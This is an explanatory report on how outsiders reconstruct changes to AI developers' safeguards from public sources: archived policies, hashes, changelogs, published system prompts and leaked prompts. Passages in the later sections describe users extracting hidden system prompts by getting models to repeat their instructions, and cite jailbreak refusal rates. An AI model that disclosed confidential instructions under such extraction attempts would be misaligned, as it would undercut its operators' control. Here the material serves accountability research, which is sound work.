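# Reconstructing how AI companies' safety policies change from public software artifacts

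## What safeguards consist of and which parts can be seen from outside

Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, add safeguards to limit the harm those models can do. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, rules about who gets access, and conditions for release. Developers revise these measures often, including between model releases, and announce only some of the changes. Researchers, journalists and regulators who want the history have to piece it together from artifacts, the files and pages that a company's products and publications leave in public.

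Companies write some artifacts, such as safety policies, for readers. They may also publish artifacts unintentionally, such as the text of an instruction or the name of a switch inside an app that people install on their own machines. How much an outsider can recover depends on which part of the system the company changed.

### A request on its way through the layers

Suppose a person asks a chat app for working code to break into a particular hospital's records server. The company has several chances to stop this. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes layers that run from written policy through training and testing to enforcement on live conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, gives a shorter list: refusals trained into the model, system-wide filters, and detection after the fact.

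Access rules apply before the model receives any input. They determine which models an account can use and how cautiously the system treats its owner. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as two products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk. A new access tier is usually public because customers need to know about it. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 9 November 2026 list Claude Mythos 5.2 as available only to organizations that have passed one of the company's verification programs. A change in how a company rates accounts leaves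 nothing for outsiders to read. A feature flag, which is a switch that turns a function on or off for some users without a new release, is only slightly more visible. Its name may appear in the app's code, but its setting for any given user does not, and two people can use the same app at the same time under different safeguards.

The request next goes to a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. Classifiers can screen the answer as well as the request. When one of Fable 5's newer classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model takes over and the user gets a notice. Software that calls the model through the API, the interface for other companies' programs, receives a refusal with a category attached. An outsider can therefore see that a classifier fired and roughly which category it fired for, but not its rules, its training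 examples or the score at which it fires. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules of its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic published a post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Without the post, the only trace would have been that people asking about their lab results landed on the weaker model less often. Some safeguards are even harder to detect. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a safeguard that users could not see, described in the first version of the Fable 5 card. Anthropic replaced that safeguard with a visible switch of models within two days of the card's release.

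If the classifier lets the request pass, the model reads it together with a system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before the user's first message. The system prompt is invisible to the user and persists across conversations (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). One line in it might tell the model to decline help with breaking into other people's computers. A company can change that line quickly because it only has to edit text, not retrain the model. *AISPA*, the paper by Lin and colleagues, reviews 3,249 instructions from the prompts of 88 commercial products and describes disclosure as rare. Some prompts become public only through leaks. Anthropic publishes prompts for its apps, but for current models its *System prompts* page carries a single version of the core prompt, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions it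 does not publish, and its prompt updates do not apply to the API. Anthropic can also add instructions to the prompt mid-conversation when a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, so even a complete published prompt may be less than what the model received.

What the model then does depends on its training. Developers use examples and rewards that make it more likely to refuse requests of this sort, and the result is stored in the weights, where nobody can read it as a rule. The examples and rewards remain private, so a change in training normally leaves only a new model name and a few scores in public. For example, on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its comparison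 scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched.

If the model answers anyway, a classifier may still block the output. If it doesn't, automated monitoring or a human reviewer may find the conversation later, and the company may warn the user or close the account. The public learns almost nothing about this last stage beyond what the company publishes in its own misuse reports.

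Written policy sets out what the other layers are for but does not act on requests directly. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product, such as attack a hospital's server. A behavior specification describes how the model ought to respond. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains its "chain of command", which covers the Spec itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A safety framework is a published policy that binds the company itself. It describes how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds a model dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include measures against misuse of deployed models. Nine define capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability (real help with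 making a biological weapon, for instance) at which stronger protections become necessary, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Policy edits are the easiest change to see because the company publishes the new text in full, but the old text may disappear at the same time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and found that companies sometimes replace a file under the same address or version label.

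### What each artifact records

The table below includes some artifacts not yet introduced. A model card is a document released with a model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards. A system card also covers the deployed product. A changelog is the developer's list of what changed between versions. A software package is a bundle of code that users install, such as a coding assistant. A code repository stores source code and the history of its edits.

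| Artifact | What it records | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions for one product at one time | The company; leaked copies circulate beyond its reach | Other versions, instructions added mid-conversation, filters, training |
| Software package | Prompts, settings and flag names that ship to users' machines | The company writes it; a public registry often hosts it | Whatever runs on the company's servers, including which flags are on |
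| Code repository | Source text with dated edits and programmers' notes | The company, though others can keep copies | Private code, and the reasons behind tersely described edits |
| Model card or system card | Test results and safeguards around the release date | The company | Later changes to prompts and filters; layers switched off for a test |
| Changelog | The changes the developer chose to list | The company | Changes left out, or listed somewhere else |
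| Safety framework | Commitments on testing for severe risks and on what follows | The company, under some legal duties | Whether the company kept them; most everyday harms |
| Usage policy | What customers may not do | The company | How, and how strictly, the company enforces it |

The company appears in every row of the third column. Investigators therefore rely heavily on captures, which are dated copies of a page or file made by a web archive or an investigator, and on their provenance, the record of where a copy came from, who obtained it and when. Rules in two jurisdictions now limit the company's control over the item in one row, its framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. Signatories of the European Union's General-Purpose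 AI Code of Practice must send each update to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models. Zhu points out that neither set of rules requires the developer to identify each changed commitment.

Cards need careful reading because they describe a product at one point in time. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 results a snapshot as of early June 2026, since it updates prompts and classifier settings on a different schedule from its models. Zhu left cards out of the collection of frameworks on similar grounds. A card's numbers may also describe only part of the product. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra card against the model alone, without the classifiers it uses in production, so those scores don't show how often a real user would get through. Both companies have edited their cards after release and list the edits in a changelog at the front. Occasionally a card directly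 states a change in safeguards. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards matched Fable 5's, except that the new model may search source code for vulnerabilities at every access level.

### Stated policy, configured safeguard, behavior

A report that a company "changed its safeguards" can refer to a change in stated policy, configured safeguards or behavior. The stated policy is the company's written account of what it, its model or its customers will do. The configured safeguards are the refusal training, prompts, filters and their thresholds, and access rules that its engineers have put in place. Behavior is what the model or the whole product does when it receives a request. A common measure of behavior is the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of requests that a model declines.

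Larkfield, an invented company, has rules that forbid its assistant to help with forged documents. A tester sends the assistant the same 200 forgery requests every month, and it declines 180 of them.

In March, Larkfield changes its stated policy by adding forged medical certificates to the banned uses on its website. The engineers do nothing, and the count stays at 180.

In April the engineers loosen the filter to block requests at a score of 0.9 instead of 0.8. The model itself refuses every test request that the filter now lets through, so the tester again counts 180 refusals. The April change altered the configured safeguard but not the policy or the measured behavior.

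In May, Larkfield retrains the model to handle spreadsheets better. It keeps the same refusal examples, prompt and filter, but the new model is more likely to fill in any form it receives, and refusals drop to 150. Nobody at Larkfield decided to permit forgery, and an outsider comparing policy documents from before and after the retraining would find no difference.

In real products, too, the three are only loosely connected. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 suggest how much configuration alone can change behavior. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in 58% of cases (±14 points) without a system prompt and in 96% (±6 points) with the near-final prompt for the claude.ai app. The weights were the same, and the gap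 is far larger than the margins of error could explain. Prompt changes were less effective when Anthropic tried to stop the underlying model from validating self-harm as a way of coping.

A new sentence in a policy is evidence only about the policy. To draw conclusions about the configuration, an investigator needs a prompt, a package or a disclosure from the company, and conclusions about behavior require a test.

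### The questions to ask of a change

An investigator can ask what changed, when, why, and whether the company announced it. The questions get harder roughly in that order.

A diff, which compares two versions of a text line by line, shows what changed. Identifying the material changes, those that alter what a commitment requires, takes some judgement because many edits only fix wording. Zhu counts an edit to a framework as material if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the company will disclose, or what consequence follows.

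Dating the change requires copies saved shortly before and after it. If an archive holds the old text from 3 March and the new text from 20 March, the edit happened between those dates, but the date printed on the document may not show exactly when. If the change was to a filter or a flag on the company's servers, there may be no copies to compare.

Outsiders mostly cannot see why a company changed a safeguard. A company might loosen a filter because of commercial pressure, many complaints about false alarms, or a better classifier that no longer needs such a wide margin. The company's own explanation is evidence, but the company has a stake in how the change is seen.

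One post is enough to show that a company announced a change, but showing that it didn't requires checking every place where the announcement might have appeared. Anthropic keeps separate changelogs for its API, its apps and its coding tool Claude Code, the last of them in a code repository, and it also announces changes in news posts and in its cards. It published the biology classifier update of 7 August 2026 as a news post. The platform release notes for that day list four changes to its tools for running agents and don't mention the classifier, so anyone who had checked only those notes would have wrongly concluded that the update was unannounced.

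Even with access to every channel, someone has to decide how specific an announcement must be. For example, it is unclear whether a company that says it has "clarified its evaluation commitments" has announced that it dropped one. When Zhu had AI coders repeat the classification of framework changes, the runs agreed less closely on whether changes were announced than on whether they were material. A redline, a marked-up copy in which the developer shows every edit, removes most of the doubt about what it disclosed, but few developers publish one. A silent change is a material change that does not appear in the developer's own account. The term does not imply a motive, because the person who wrote the changelog may not have known about the edit.

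## Collecting versions, preserving them and dating a change

An investigator comparing two versions of a policy needs copies of both, and companies do not always keep the older one online. Zhu's study of safety frameworks is a good model for collecting them because Zhu released the files with a record of where each came from. The collection has 52 entries, of which 43 are framework texts and nine are companion documents. Zhu consulted the companion documents in case a commitment missing from a framework had only moved elsewhere. Thirty-five files came from the companies, one of them through a gated portal, and 14 came from the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages. Zhu knew about the other three versions but could not retrieve them.

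### Listing the versions and storing the files

The first step is to list every version known to exist. Zhu checked the companies' framework pages and version histories first, then their announcement posts, then the Internet Archive's list of captures. A good version history saves a lot of effort. For example, the 14 May 2025 entry in Anthropic's history of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the new version number (2.2) and describes the edit, a footnote that widened the group of insiders the policy's stricter security standard does not have to stop.

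Other people's trackers, such as The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower, can reveal versions an investigator would otherwise miss. Zhu used them only for leads and always looked for the document itself. That caution is sensible, especially with automated trackers that compare whole web pages. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* logged changes to Meta's framework page in July 2026 when Meta had only swapped items in the related-news box. One entry described the swap as an update to the framework's "featured examples or case studies".

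Zhu also refused to infer a missing version from a gap in the numbering. Meta numbered its first published framework 1.1, and its change log lists no version 1.0. Searching by title can miss versions too, because companies rename their frameworks. Meta's Frontier AI Framework became the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in 2026, and xAI has also renamed its framework. Web addresses change as well, so *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), which traced the privacy policies of AI products, had to use site maps to find each policy's earlier addresses.

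For each version, Zhu kept the file exactly as published, a plain-text extraction, a cryptographic hash, and a note of the source and date. Comparison software reads the extraction, but the original file is also necessary because extraction introduces errors. The text extracted from OpenAI's April 2025 framework repeats one passage because the PDF has a second copy of it on top of the first. Microsoft's original file had broken text, with "lor" in place of "low or". Someone with only the extractions might have mistaken either problem for an edit.

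Such errors are common. For *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, researchers returned to the original addresses and tried to reproduce the stored text. They could download a file byte-for-byte identical to the archived one for 23% of the PDF records, but could reproduce the stored text exactly for only 8%. Investigators should therefore run the same extraction software on both versions before comparing them. The results are also a reason to save files promptly. The researchers could still download 83% of the PDFs recorded in June 2025, but only 18% of those from February 2013. AI companies' policies may stay online for more or less time than German academic PDFs, but investigators can't count on finding them later.

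### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Zhu used SHA-256, which reads every byte of the file and produces a number usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash.

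The investigator computes the hash when the file arrives. Anyone who later computes it again and gets the same result knows that the stored copy has not changed since. The hash also helps with catching replacements. An investigator can download the company's file again next month and, if the hash differs, knows that the company has put up a different file, even if the title, version number and address are the same. Zhu's records for two copies of Meta's framework look like this:

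| Field | Earlier file | Later file |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Frontier AI Framework | Frontier AI Framework |
| Version number | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Document date | 3 February 2025 | 3 February 2025 |
| Source | Internet Archive | Internet Archive |
| Start of the hash | 9fa301d | 8f88ef3 |

A hash does not show who wrote a file or when it went online. A dishonest investigator could forge a policy and hash the forgery, and every later check would succeed. The record should therefore also state where each file came from, so that a skeptical reader can fetch it independently and compare hashes. Zhu also checked some of the texts against nine passages that an earlier assessment of the frameworks had quoted by page number, and all nine matched.

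Keeping the hashes in one place is also risky, since someone who can alter a file may be able to alter its hash too. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes publishing the hash of each archived page in a small file and saving copies of that file in several independent web archives. A variant that batches the records of many pages made checking 4.46 times faster, which helps an archive with millions of pages but makes little difference for 52 documents. Zhu put the files and hashes in a public code repository and deposited a copy with Zenodo, an archive for research data. When a company replaces a document, Zhu adds a row for the new file and keeps the old one.

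### Same label, different text

Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework file without giving it a new version number. Seven companies did this, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In every case Zhu needed the Internet Archive for at least one of the two texts, because the company's website did not have both.

Most of the replacements were harmless. OpenAI changed the style of a dash and added a comma. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed broken text. Magic, a small AI developer, updated the benchmark scores used to explain one of its triggers but did not change the trigger. All of these edits changed the hash, so an investigator who finds a new hash still has to read both texts to learn whether the policy changed.

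Meta's replacement file narrowed the scope of its framework. The version published on 3 February 2025 applied to forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The later file, which Zhu labels 28 March 2025, leaves out "match or". If the best existing model scores 80 on some measure of capability and Meta is about to finish one that also scores 80, only the February text covers Meta's model. The edited sentence sets the scope of the whole document, so the deletion also excludes such a model from every test and threshold that follows.

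Meta's own records do not show this edit. The change log attached to its 2026 framework has two entries, an "Initial version" of 3 February 2025 and the new version of 7 April 2026. The second entry quotes the March wording as the definition that Meta was replacing, so a reader who relied on the log would conclude that the framework had never covered models that only matched the frontier. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, holds an unofficial plain-text copy of the framework from Meta (2025) with the earlier wording, "match or exceed".

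The same replacement contained one other material change. Meta changed the condition in its rule against releasing a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Meta describes a threat scenario as only part of the path to a catastrophe, so this edit may have tightened the rule while the other edit narrowed the set of models it covered. Zhu judged the remaining differences between the two files, such as American spellings, immaterial.

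Sometimes the old text disappears and no archive has it. Anthropic publishes a second safety document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's transparency law. When it announced the document, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The current file's changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its hosting portal by the time Zhu collected the documents, and these are the three versions Zhu could not retrieve.

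The changelog is fairly detailed. The entry for 8 June 2026, for instance, records that Anthropic revised its threshold for the production of novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". But the entry gives neither the old threshold nor the new one, so a reader needs saved copies of the earlier files to tell whether Anthropic raised or lowered it.

### Dating a change

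How much the captures on either side of an edit help to date it depends on what else happened in between.

In another example with the invented company Larkfield, an archive captures its policy on 1 June, when it promises outside testing before every release. Larkfield releases a new model on 8 June without outside testing, and when the archive captures the page again on 15 June, the promise is gone. If Larkfield deleted the promise on 5 June, it changed its rules and then acted within them, but if it did so on 12 June, it broke its own policy and then removed the evidence. The two captures fit both accounts, and using the midpoint of the interval as a best guess doesn't help because the midpoint is the release date.

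Let *a* be the time of the last capture of the old text, *b* the time of the first capture of the new text, and *r* the time of the release. The edit came before the release if *b* < *r* and after it if *a* > *r*. If *r* lies between *a* and *b*, the order cannot be determined from these captures, but one more capture can be enough. A copy of Larkfield's page from 7 June without the promise would show that the deletion came before the release, while a copy from 9 June with the promise would show that it came after. A copy from 7 June with the promise would narrow the interval to eight days but leave the order open.

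Two captures also show only the net change between them. Larkfield may have edited the page three times in those two weeks, or removed the promise, restored it and removed it again. An investigator can write that the promise disappeared between 1 and 15 June, but not that Larkfield made a single edit.

The last capture of the old text is half of the evidence for dating a change, and it is easy to discard by accident when removing duplicates. The privacy-policy researchers kept only the first copy of each distinct text, with its timestamp. This suited their purpose of finding and classifying edits (they annotated 3,463). But if an archive held Larkfield's old text on 1 March, 1 April and 1 June, keeping only the March copy would widen the interval in which the change could have happened from 14 days to 106.

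A company can write a policy, publish it and put it into force on different days, so even an exact date may not be the date of the event being studied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has "Effective July 8, 2026" on its cover, which shows when the policy applies but not when it was drafted or uploaded. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) confirms that Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, but the law it was written to comply with did not take effect until 1 January 2026.

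One decision can also have different dates in different documents. Anthropic's compliance changelog for 24 July 2026 records a revised threshold for automated AI research, made to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. By Anthropic's own dates, the two documents had different thresholds for sixteen days, so an investigator dating the change has to specify which document they mean.

Dates inside a replaced file are particularly unreliable because companies often leave the original date in place. Google DeepMind, however, appended a page of updates to one of its replacements, dating a corrected link to 21 March 2025. Such notes are worth recording, but they are the company's account of the date, whereas a capture is evidence from a third party.

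### How far to trust a web archive

A web archive doesn't hold everything a visitor would have seen. *PixelConfig* (2026) looked for the Meta Pixel, a tracking script that many websites install, on live sites and in their latest Wayback Machine captures. The captures were missing about 51% of the installations on popular sites and about 40% of those on health sites. The paper attributes most of this shortfall to the archiving process. For the separate files that configure the script, coverage was worse for health sites. The archive had a configuration file from within a year of the live visit for 68.3% of the trackers on popular sites, but only 18.1% of those on health sites.

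Tracking scripts are harder to capture than policy text, so these percentages should not be applied to safety frameworks. They are a better guide to the interactive parts of a company's site, such as a help center or a portal that loads documents through scripts. If something is missing from a capture of those parts, that is weak evidence that it was missing from the page.

Replaying a script is unreliable even when the archive has captured it. Archives commonly store the browser's requests and the server's responses, and a visitor's browser then runs the page's code again. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) explains that the result can differ from the original because the code may depend on the current time, a random number or the resources of the visitor's machine, and because browsers change over the years.

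In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) measured how consistently archived pages replay. Over 442 days, they downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each, and hashed each page together with its images, style sheets and scripts. An archived page is supposed to stay fixed, so every download should have given the same hash. But 88.45% of the pages gave more than one hash, and about one in six of those gave a different hash every time.

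An archived page's hash can change without anyone tampering with the page, because archives add banners with current information, rewrite links to point to archived copies, and gain or lose files that the page needs. An investigator should therefore download a capture once, store it, and hash the stored file. For most pages, hashing the replayed version again at each check would eventually raise a false alarm. A PDF is easier to deal with than a web page because the whole policy is in one file.

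Archived web pages can also combine parts from different times. The date in a capture's address applies only to the main page, and the archive fills in every other part with the copy nearest in time. Aturban and colleagues describe a capture of the broadcaster NPR's home page whose logo came from about three minutes later. The gap can be years. If a policy page loads its text from a separate file, the investigator has to find that file's capture date. Otherwise, a page dated March could display wording from June, and the bounds on the edit's date would be wrong.

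Deliberate alteration is a more remote worry. In 2018 lawyers for the television host Joy-Ann Reid supported her claim that someone had compromised her old blog, the archived copies of it, or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues point out that an independent record of the pages' contents would have strengthened the Archive's case. A company could make the same claim about an embarrassing capture, and the best answer is a second copy from another archive.

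New captures are getting harder to obtain, at least for news. Lozo (2026) cites an April count by *Wired* of 241 sites that refused the Internet Archive's crawler, the program that collects pages, because publishers feared AI companies would train on the copies. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports a later count by Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, and heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that European media are also on the list.

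These counts cover publishers and don't show how many AI developers block the archive. Blocking by publishers affects this kind of research mostly indirectly, because a press report may be the only outside evidence of when a company announced a change or what a spokesperson said about it. Investigators should save their own copies of the policies and of any press reports they rely on. Services such as Perma.cc capture a page on request, so investigators don't have to wait for a crawler.

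### 205 changes in vulnerability policies

These methods can work across dozens of companies at once. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied vulnerability policies, which set out what security flaws a company wants outside researchers to report and how to report them. Some companies also pay for reports through bug bounties. An AI company's policy also covers whether it accepts reports that someone has tricked its model into ignoring its safeguards.

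Piao and colleagues started with 264 companies that sell AI products and found 48 whose policies explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They collected older versions of these policies from the Internet Archive and from the changelogs of bug-bounty platforms, which are outside services that run reporting programs for many companies. They used a script to find the passages that had changed, then read each update and extracted 205 distinct changes to the AI-related parts of the policies.

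The platform changelogs are a valuable second source because they belong to neither the company nor a web archive. They can show edits made between two captures. For two companies that had no archived pages, Piao and colleagues used public announcements, which gave only approximate dates for when each policy first included AI vulnerabilities.

The total of 205 is probably too low, because several edits between two captures look like one, and an edit that the company reversed before the next capture does not appear in either. Piao and colleagues chose the 48 companies because their policies mentioned AI at the time of the study, so the sample would also miss a company that had once invited reports about its AI and later deleted every mention. Such removals are important to research on weakened safeguards. To find them, an investigator should start with the old captures and follow every company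 forward, including those whose current policy doesn't mention AI.

Capture dates can also affect the study's finding that companies clarified their policies on AI vulnerabilities later than academic research and real incidents would have suggested. A new clause can only be captured after it is published, so capture dates make companies look slower than they were. A delay of a few weeks would matter little in a comparison that spans years, but it could reverse the answer to a narrower question, such as whether a company changed its policy before or after a particular incident.

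## Using published and leaked system prompts

Anthropic's system prompts are the easiest to study because the company publishes them with dates. The software developer Simon Willison reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) that the company began in August 2024 with the prompts for three models, all dated 12 July 2024, and promised to record later changes. Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, counted 29 versions. The prompt for Claude Opus 3 has about 350 words, and the one for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has about 3,200. But the prompts didn't grow steadily. The longest in Copes' sample, from November 2024, has about 4,100 words because its entry gives nearly the same instructions twice, once for conversations that include images and once for those that don't.

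Anthropic originally kept the whole archive on one page and used bold type to mark changes between dated versions of the same model's prompt. Entries for new models did not mark changes from the previous model's prompt, so readers had to find those themselves.

Willison solved this with Git, a version-control program that stores successive dated snapshots of a set of files, called commits. In April 2026 Willison had the coding tool Claude Code split the page into one file per model and one per model family, then commit the versions in order, using the publication dates on Anthropic's page. As Willison explains in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026), three Git commands then work on the prompts. *Log* lists the versions by date, *diff* compares any two of them, and *blame* shows which version last changed each line. For example, a reader can find out when a rule on self-harm took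 its present form by running *blame* on the current file.

Willison calls the commit dates in the reconstructed history fake because they repeat Anthropic's own date labels. The history therefore can't show whether Anthropic edited an old entry without changing its date. Detecting such an edit requires copies of the page saved at the time. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a rebuilt collection that checks Anthropic's site once a day, so investigators should be able to date later edits to within about a day.

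The rebuilt version also compares prompts word by word. A paragraph in these files usually occupies a single line, so a line-by-line diff flags the whole paragraph when one word changes. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarizes each edit. Willison didn't trust Claude with this job because text from its own system prompt might affect its judgment.

### The edits between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7

Anthropic dated the prompt for Opus 4.6 5 February 2026 and the prompt for Opus 4.7 16 April 2026. The two texts differ on safety as follows:

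| Subject | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | A general instruction to be cautious and a definition of a minor | A separate block of five rules, including extreme caution for the rest of a conversation after one refusal |
| Disordered eating | Do not encourage it; suggest a working helpline | Also give no numbers, targets or step-by-step plans for diet or exercise once a user shows signs of it |
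| Suicide and self-harm | No rule on naming methods during safety planning | Do not name methods, even to say what the person should remove from reach |
| Conversations that seem risky | No general rule | Give shorter replies |
| Users who want to stop | No rule | Do not ask them to stay |
| Yes-or-no questions on contested issues | No rule | Claude may decline to give a one-word answer |
| Weapons and malicious code | Two detailed paragraphs | No change |

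*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) highlights four of these edits, on child safety, disordered eating, users who want to stop, and one-word answers. It omits two other safeguards, the rule about suicide methods and the advice to give shorter replies. Willison was only writing highlights, but an investigator who relied on them would miss a third of the safety edits. The older prompt already told Claude not to encourage "disordered or unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise", so Anthropic was extending an existing rule, although Willison notes that the older prompt did not mention disordered eating by name.

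The 4.7 prompt contains every safety rule from the 4.6 prompt. Anthropic rewrote the weapons rule between the 4.5 and 4.6 prompts, so this comparison misses the change. The Opus 4.5 prompt of 18 January 2026 has a single sentence ruling out help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The 4.6 version also covers explosives and other harmful substances, and bars Claude from justifying an answer by assuming that the user is a legitimate researcher.

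Investigators should compare prompts from the same line of models. Anthropic published a prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, between the two Opus releases. That prompt tells Claude to offer crisis resources immediately to anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts, and to avoid making people over-reliant on it. Neither Opus prompt has these rules. An investigator who put all three prompts in date order would wrongly conclude that Anthropic added two safeguards in February and dropped them in April.

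Even within one line, each new prompt accompanies a newly trained model. The 4.6 prompt told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and the 4.7 prompt did not. Willison presumes that the new model no longer overused them. If so, training had made the instruction unnecessary, and the same could be true of a safety rule that disappears. (The ban on the three words was back in September, in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1.)

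### Rules outside the published text

Anthropic's warning that it doesn't publish other versions of the core prompt is fairly recent. It doesn't appear in a copy of the page whose newest entry is Opus 4.7, which dates that copy to 16 April 2026 or later. Researchers who used the archive before Anthropic added the warning had less reason to suspect that a rule missing from the page might still be in the product.

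For example, the Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, but the Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described a procedure for ending conversations and said it came from a separate block of instructions after the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one was detailed and the published text contained nothing like it. Anthropic may have moved the rule to an unpublished block.

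Rules can also move from unpublished instructions into the published prompt. In September 2026, the published prompt for Fable 5.1 included a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics, but a similar rule had been in the product for over a year. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes a leaked copy from May 2025 in which the unpublished instructions for web search already told Claude never to quote lyrics in any form.

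The same release removed several rules against encouraging dependence on Claude from the published prompt. According to Luna's summary, the earlier prompt had told Claude not to thank users merely for reaching out, invite them to keep talking or repeat its willingness to talk. Anthropic may have deleted these rules or moved them elsewhere, and the archive doesn't show which. An investigator can report that the rules disappeared from the published prompt between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but would need a leaked copy of the full prompt or a test of the model to say that Anthropic dropped the safeguard.

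### Checking that a leaked prompt is genuine

Most companies don't publish their prompts, although xAI posts some of the prompts for its Grok models in a code repository. Others become public mainly when users get a model to repeat its instructions and share the result. Volunteers gather these texts in public collections. Investigators can sometimes read the prompts in coding tools directly from the software.

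A model asked for its prompt may make one up. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so an invented prompt tends to change between attempts, while a copied one stays much the same. Maintainers of the collections told Lin and colleagues that they extract each prompt several times in independent chat sessions and check that it fits the product. In July 2025 Willison tested the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode by extracting it repeatedly and got the same text every time.

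Getting the same text in repeated sessions shows that it is stable, but not that it is complete or belongs to the right product. In the same month, a user obtained what looked like the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4. Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web, found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 and repeated that, in which case every new session could have produced the same wrong prompt.

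Investigators can also check a leak by searching earlier leaks for its unusual phrases. In August 2025 someone extracted a short hidden prompt that OpenAI apparently adds when other companies' software calls GPT-5. Willison could not reproduce the extraction, but he found the phrase "desired oververbosity" in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. The model's description of this setting also matched the value in the leaked text. Willison judged the leak probably accurate, which seems about right.

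Lin and colleagues checked for agreement between collections on a larger scale. They had taken 88 prompts from six public repositories, and for each prompt they looked for the same product in the other five. They measured the overlap between two copies as

overlap = 2*M* / (*A* + *B*)

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *A* and *B* are the lengths of the copies. Two copies of 10,000 characters each that match on 9,000 have an overlap of 90%.

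Fifty of the 88 prompts had a match in another repository. For 22 of these, the best match overlapped by more than 70%. Twelve of the 22 exceeded 90%, and eight of those 12 were at least 99% identical. For the 38 prompts with no match, authenticity depends on the maintainers' own checks. Only a quarter of the prompts have a second copy that overlaps by more than 70%, yet Lin and colleagues conclude that the comparison demonstrates the dataset's reliability.

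The formula lowers the score when copies differ in length, so a low score doesn't mean that a prompt is fake. Their copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while another repository's has 237,000 because it includes full technical definitions of the model's tools. Even if the longer file contained every character of the shorter one, the overlap would be 2 × 102 / (102 + 237), or 60%. Other low scores come from comparing copies from different dates or generations. For example, the GPT-5 prompt overlapped by only 26.1% with a copy extracted on another day with different tools.

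High scores can also mislead, because copies in two collections may not be independent. Two people may each have extracted the prompt, one maintainer may have copied the other's file, or both may have saved the same social media post. The overlap could be 99% in all three cases. Small flaws can help distinguish these cases. If both copies have the same typing error or break off at the same word, they probably share an origin. If each has gaps that the other fills, they are more likely to be separate extractions.

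Agreement between collections also doesn't confirm that a leaked prompt is filed under the right model. Anthropic's official prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were identical except for the details of the model and one full stop, so checking a leaked copy's wording wouldn't reveal that it was filed under the wrong one.

### Leaked copies compared with official ones

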